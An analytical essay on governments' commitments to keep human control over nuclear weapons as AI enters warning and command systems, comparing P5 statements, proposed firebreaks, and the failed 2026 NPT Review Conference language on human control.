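Gryazin proposes a common agenda for the P5 that covers human control, communication about incidents, and the treatment of AI-generated assessments in warning systems. Under the last item, the five governments would discuss the information that reaches a leader as well as the leader's decision. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe could look at AI in conventional exercises and incidents, since its Vienna Document already requires members to exchange military information and announce major activities. Gryazin adds that the organisation should not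 seek disclosure of sensitive nuclear systems. This limit makes the proposal more realistic but leaves the warning centres closed to outsiders.

### A treaty or quicker steps

Gryazin was responding to the Rome Declaration, which participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly adopted in July 2026. The text, published as The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), says that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It calls for a treaty against "the reckless integration of artificial intelligence" into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It also calls on nuclear states to carry out fail-safe reviews, lower alert levels, extend decision time and move away from launching on warning.

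In a September editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) asked the major nuclear-armed states to commit formally to effective human control, "ideally" in a binding agreement. Kimball calls changeable national policies and executive orders inadequate because a treaty would bind a state more firmly than a statement that the next president can drop.

But a treaty would take years, and the conditions are bad. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House thinks rebuilding the superpower-era system of treaties is unlikely to work in a world of three nuclear "peers", although it sees more room for agreement on AI than on other nuclear questions. Negotiators would also have to define "reckless", which Saltini's unfinished scoring system was meant to do. States that would accept an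 unverifiable pledge may want proof before they accept a binding restriction on their own forces.

Gryazin thinks the treaty deserves serious consideration, but would start confidence-building measures in parallel to establish practices the treaty could build on. This seems right, because negotiators would have something specific to write down if governments had already exchanged definitions of human control and procedures for AI incidents. Governments might take the easy steps and stop, but if they waited for the treaty, they would have neither the measures nor a treaty.

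### Firebreaks

The Firebreaks project is supposed to produce the specific measures that the pledge lacks. On its project page, the European Leadership Network (ELN) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient to prevent every conceivable kind of accident. The partners plan to write a menu of policies, test them in tabletop exercises for the United States, and then, in a second phase, ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the policies would work there. The ELN is mainly involved in the second phase. The page lists no finished measures.

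"Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations", which appeared in *Arms Control Today* in November 2026, has almost the same title as the project but is not a Firebreaks report. The Arms Control Association, which publishes the journal, lists it under remarks and names one author, Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In his September speech of that title (*Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*), Shanahan (2026) argued that the most consequential risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes "what commanders believe to be true", including AI in conventional military systems, rather than from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons.

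Kimball has suggested the most concrete firebreaks so far. AI that assists with early warning and launch systems should have no physical connection to launch authority. Armed forces should not use AI-assisted software to select targets for nuclear war plans, or to choose new ones once a nuclear war has begun. States should regularly report on the AI tools in their command systems to an international group of experts, and Kimball's September editorial adds independent audits.

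Physical separation is the easiest of these to check, at least for a state's own auditors, who can establish whether a connection exists without understanding the model. It would stop a faulty model from launching anything directly, but the model's output could still convince a president that an attack was under way.

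## What the nuclear-armed states have promised

By mid-2026, all five nuclear-weapon states had promised in writing to keep some form of human control over nuclear weapons. They did so separately or in smaller groups. Some of the promises cover only the leader's final decision, while others also cover the warnings and advice that inform it, where AI is most likely to have a role.

### From avoiding war to human control

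On 3 January 2022, the leaders of the P5 issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races. Its central line is that "nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The leaders also said they intended to strengthen their national measures against unauthorised or unintended use, but they did not mention AI. Saltini's joint pledge would build on this statement, which all five governments agreed to less than two months before Russia invaded Ukraine.

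France, the United Kingdom and the United States then went further without Russia and China. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), they listed ways they were carrying out the January statement, including a promise to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" (that is, their use).

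This working paper is numbered NPT/CONF.2020/WP.70, although it was submitted in July 2022. The pandemic delayed the 2020 Review Conference until August 2022, and the United Nations kept the original year in the conference's name and document numbers.

The paper doesn't mention AI either, so the promise in it applies as much to an old rule-based program as to a language model. The three governments offered the clause for the whole conference to endorse, but in the same paper they accused Russia of "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric", so Russia was never likely to support it. The conference ended without an agreed document because Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

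China joined a narrower statement two years later. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). Asia Financial reported that China's official summary made the same point.

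Affirming the need for human control is weaker than promising that "we will maintain" it, as the three Western governments did in 2022. The affirmation therefore added little to what the United States had already promised. It was still a real step for China, whose official documents had not addressed AI in nuclear systems when Saltini studied them in 2023.

### One radar track under two promises

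Suppose a radar picks up a piece of space debris and an AI system classifies it as an incoming warhead. The system ranks four possible responses and puts a nuclear strike first. An officer forwards the results, and the president reads a summary, talks to advisers and orders the strike.

The United States would have kept to the Biden–Xi affirmation, because a human made the decision to use nuclear weapons. The affirmation's wording does not cover the classification or the ranking.

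The 2022 working paper, on any ordinary reading, covers both the classification and the ranking. The classification informed the president's decision, and it was surely critical if nobody would have called the president without it. The ranking informed the decision too, because a leader with a few minutes may never consider the option ranked fourth. The three governments also promised procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action".

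However, it is unclear what human control over the classification would require. An officer who must confirm each classification before it is passed on plainly has control. An officer who watches the classifications and can cancel one is "on the loop", and a government might count that as enough. The officer in the example only forwarded the results, which is involvement but hardly control. A government could also argue that one radar's output is not critical because a second sensor has to agree with it, or that classifying an object is not an "action".

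No state has fully set out which actions this wording reserves for humans, and Su and colleagues suggest starting from governments' published accounts of nuclear decision-making. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine, for example, includes the receipt of data on ballistic missile launches. US Strategic Command nominates and vets targets, and India has an executive council that provides information to the political council that can authorise use. If states listed such functions and marked which ones need a human, they would settle most of the radar case.

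The case is hypothetical but plausible. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped to interpret "vast data streams". The commander did not say whether those streams included missile-warning data.

### What each government has said

The Arms Control Association has collected the wording governments use. Most of it covers the radar classification less clearly than the 2022 working paper does.

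| Source of the promise | Wording | Does it cover the radar classification? |
|---|---|---|
| UK defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Probably not |
| US posture review, October 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" need a human in the loop | Yes, if the classification is critical |
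| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | A human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes, but the human's task is unclear |
| China's arms control white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Probably not, since a radar is not a weapon |
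| Russia's report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| India's statement in Geneva, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Only if classifying an object is a decision |
| Pakistan's reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Support for "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Probably not |

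France has no separate formula in this collection. Its 2026 report to the NPT conference refers to the 2022 working paper. Israel and North Korea do not appear in the collection.

The American wording has changed. The 2022 posture review also promised a human in the loop for decisions to *terminate* nuclear use, which the working paper did not mention. Congress then endorsed a narrower principle, covering only how the armed forces carry out a president's decision. In May 2026 the Trump administration restored the word "informing" but left out the phrase "all actions critical to". This could make the promise wider, because it no longer applies only to critical actions, or weaker, because one person somewhere in the process might be enough. Either way, an administration from the other party has kept the commitment, which matters more than the missing phrase.

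"In the loop" also fits warning systems poorly. The Pentagon defined the term in 2012 for weapons that engage targets, but a program that classifies a radar track does not engage a target. For conventional weapons, the Pentagon asks only for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Su and colleagues describe as a lower standard. A sensor that serves both conventional and nuclear forces could therefore fall under either standard, and the governments' promises do not make clear which one applies.

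British ministers made their promise "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", so they clearly did not mean to rule out such use. Asked in 2025 about AI in nuclear command, the Ministry of Defence said that research into the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way. The phrase "human political control" implies that an elected leader is in charge, but that leader could still depend on a machine-generated account of an attack. China similarly says in its white paper that human beings must take "ultimate responsibility", but a leader can be responsible for a decision without having been able to judge it.

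Russia's position has changed the most. In December 2024, the commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the technology needed more study. That reason could disappear as the technology improves. In the same month, Russia told the UN that it considered human control an important constraint on AI-enabled weapons. But it opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" in international agreements because international law does not define them.

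Russia is right that the terms are undefined, and the radar case shows how widely they can be interpreted. But a government that cared about the definitions could propose some. Russia's 2026 report is less conditional than the commander's remark, since it describes human judgement as decisive on an ongoing basis and mentions strict oversight by the country's highest leaders. The available English version is an unofficial machine translation, so its wording cannot be compared closely with the American text.

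Russia also seems unlikely to explain much more. *Messages from Moscow*, in the newsletter strategicsimplicity, quotes the same Russian report's argument that more openness by default is no "definitive or fail-safe way" to lower the risk of nuclear war and could even backfire.

### Why non-nuclear states objected to the clause

The United States tried to spread the 2022 wording beyond its two co-authors. It included similar language in the first version of its political declaration on responsible military AI in February 2023, but the clause was missing from the version it asked other governments to support that November. Su and colleagues report that officials from states without nuclear weapons had questioned the principle in closed meetings, worrying that stressing human control might make human decisions to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

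This account is second-hand, but the objection is plausible. A government that wants nobody to use nuclear weapons gains little by signing a text about who may use them. However, a promise about AI is then lost too, and losing it doesn't make a human decision to launch less likely.

The clause reappeared in 2024 in the non-binding Blueprint for Action from the REAIM summit in Seoul. The Blueprint calls human control "especially crucial" and repeats the working paper's language about informing and executing decisions. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan endorsed it. Pakistan thus supports a text that covers the radar classification as well as its own narrower formula.

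China did not sign the Blueprint, but two months later Xi agreed to the narrower wording with Biden. China may have been unwilling to make promises about the steps before a decision. However, the Blueprint covers military AI in general, so China could have declined to sign it for other reasons.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The NPT's members came close to endorsing human control in a common text in May 2026. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided over the Review Conference, circulated a first draft of the final document on 6 May. It called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). Many governments supported this language, but several wanted it to cover decisions on nuclear use as well. The difference matters because a state can keep its warheads guarded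 and locked while software shapes the decision to launch them.

Several governments also complained that the draft did too little about AI in nuclear command. The next version, from 13 May, named AI among the risks from emerging technologies, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. In *One Day To Go*, Elbahtimy (2026) reports that the 21 May draft dropped two calls made in the previous draft, one for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" and one for measures to reduce the risks of AI. Viet had replaced both with a general reference to discussing the "risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies".

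*The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) says that only Russia opposed the language on AI in nuclear command. It also says the language disappeared only in the final draft of 22 May, but Elbahtimy's dating is more convincing because it comes from a direct comparison of the drafts. The claim about Russia may still be right, though it rests on Rauf's account. If it is, Russia opposed shared language on AI in nuclear command while telling the conference that human judgement was decisive in its own nuclear forces.

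The other four may not have fought hard for the clause. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball do not say that the five also targeted the language on human control. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the American delegate said at the close that the United States had been ready to accept the fourth revision. That revision no longer mentioned human control.

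Viet never put the final draft forward for adoption, mainly because the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never have nuclear weapons and Iran refused to accept it. AI did not cause the conference to fail, and keeping the human-control clause would not have resolved the dispute over Iran.

The failure also deprived the treaty's members of a way to question the nuclear-weapon states. The final draft would have scheduled discussions of the five states' national reports at the next Review Conference, in 2031. Under the draft that Elbahtimy examined, each of the five would have had its own session, and the UN's disarmament office would have circulated questions in advance. Rauf notes that the final version moved these discussions from open meetings to private ones. Other governments could still have used them to ask which actions count as critical.

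### How far the promises meet the requests

In February 2025, Saltini complained that not all five states had explicitly declared that humans should have the final say, and noted that Russia had made no statement like the others'. That October, Su and colleagues found no clear official Russian position on AI and nuclear weapons. The criticism of Russia is out of date since its 2026 report, but outsiders still can't verify that any of the five states is doing what it promised.

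The Arms Control Association says all five have affirmed the principle. However, Perry World House wrote in 2026 that governments had made no formal commitments to renounce AI that launches weapons by itself. Both can be true if "formal" means binding under international law. Governments have declared policies, and the US Congress has put one into domestic law, but a later government or Congress could change them.

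The five have not turned their separate promises into the joint pledge. Liang and Flatoff (2026), in *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference*, reported that the P5 met in Casablanca before the Review Conference but were unlikely to issue a joint statement there. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed nuclear weapons in Beijing on 14 May, but Trump said afterwards that he didn't "want to say anybody committed". In July, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks about them.

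A narrow pledge should not be hard to word. The United States and China have already accepted the Biden–Xi wording, France and the United Kingdom have promised more, and nothing in Russia's report conflicts with it. All five could probably sign such a pledge without changing how they operate, so it would do nothing about the radar classification. But abandoning the promise quietly would become more awkward for any of them, and the pledge could give them a reason to start discussing definitions.

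A pledge based on the 2022 working paper would be closer to the wider wording in Saltini's companion paper, which covered "critical decision-making processes". Such a pledge would be harder to get, because China and Russia have not promised human control over the actions that inform a decision. The three states that have made this promise have not explained what it requires.

The ELN cannot take credit for the earliest commitments. The British strategy and the working paper both predate Saltini's 2023 report, and an American government commission recommended in 2021 that key states affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use. Later statements resemble what Saltini asked for, but the earlier ones do too, so the resemblance is not evidence that the report influenced them.

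The promises fall furthest short of Gryazin's minimum standard. The working paper's commitment to give leaders enough time meets one part of that standard, but none of the human-control clauses requires anyone to tell a leader that an assessment came from AI, or ensures that the leader can challenge it. Su and colleagues quote a December 2024 article by Saltini and Pan, which argued that such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and a governance framework. That is a little harsh, because a government that has publicly reserved the decision for humans would have to break its word to automate it. But the criticism is fair in one respect, since the promises do little to help a president recognise a false alarm.
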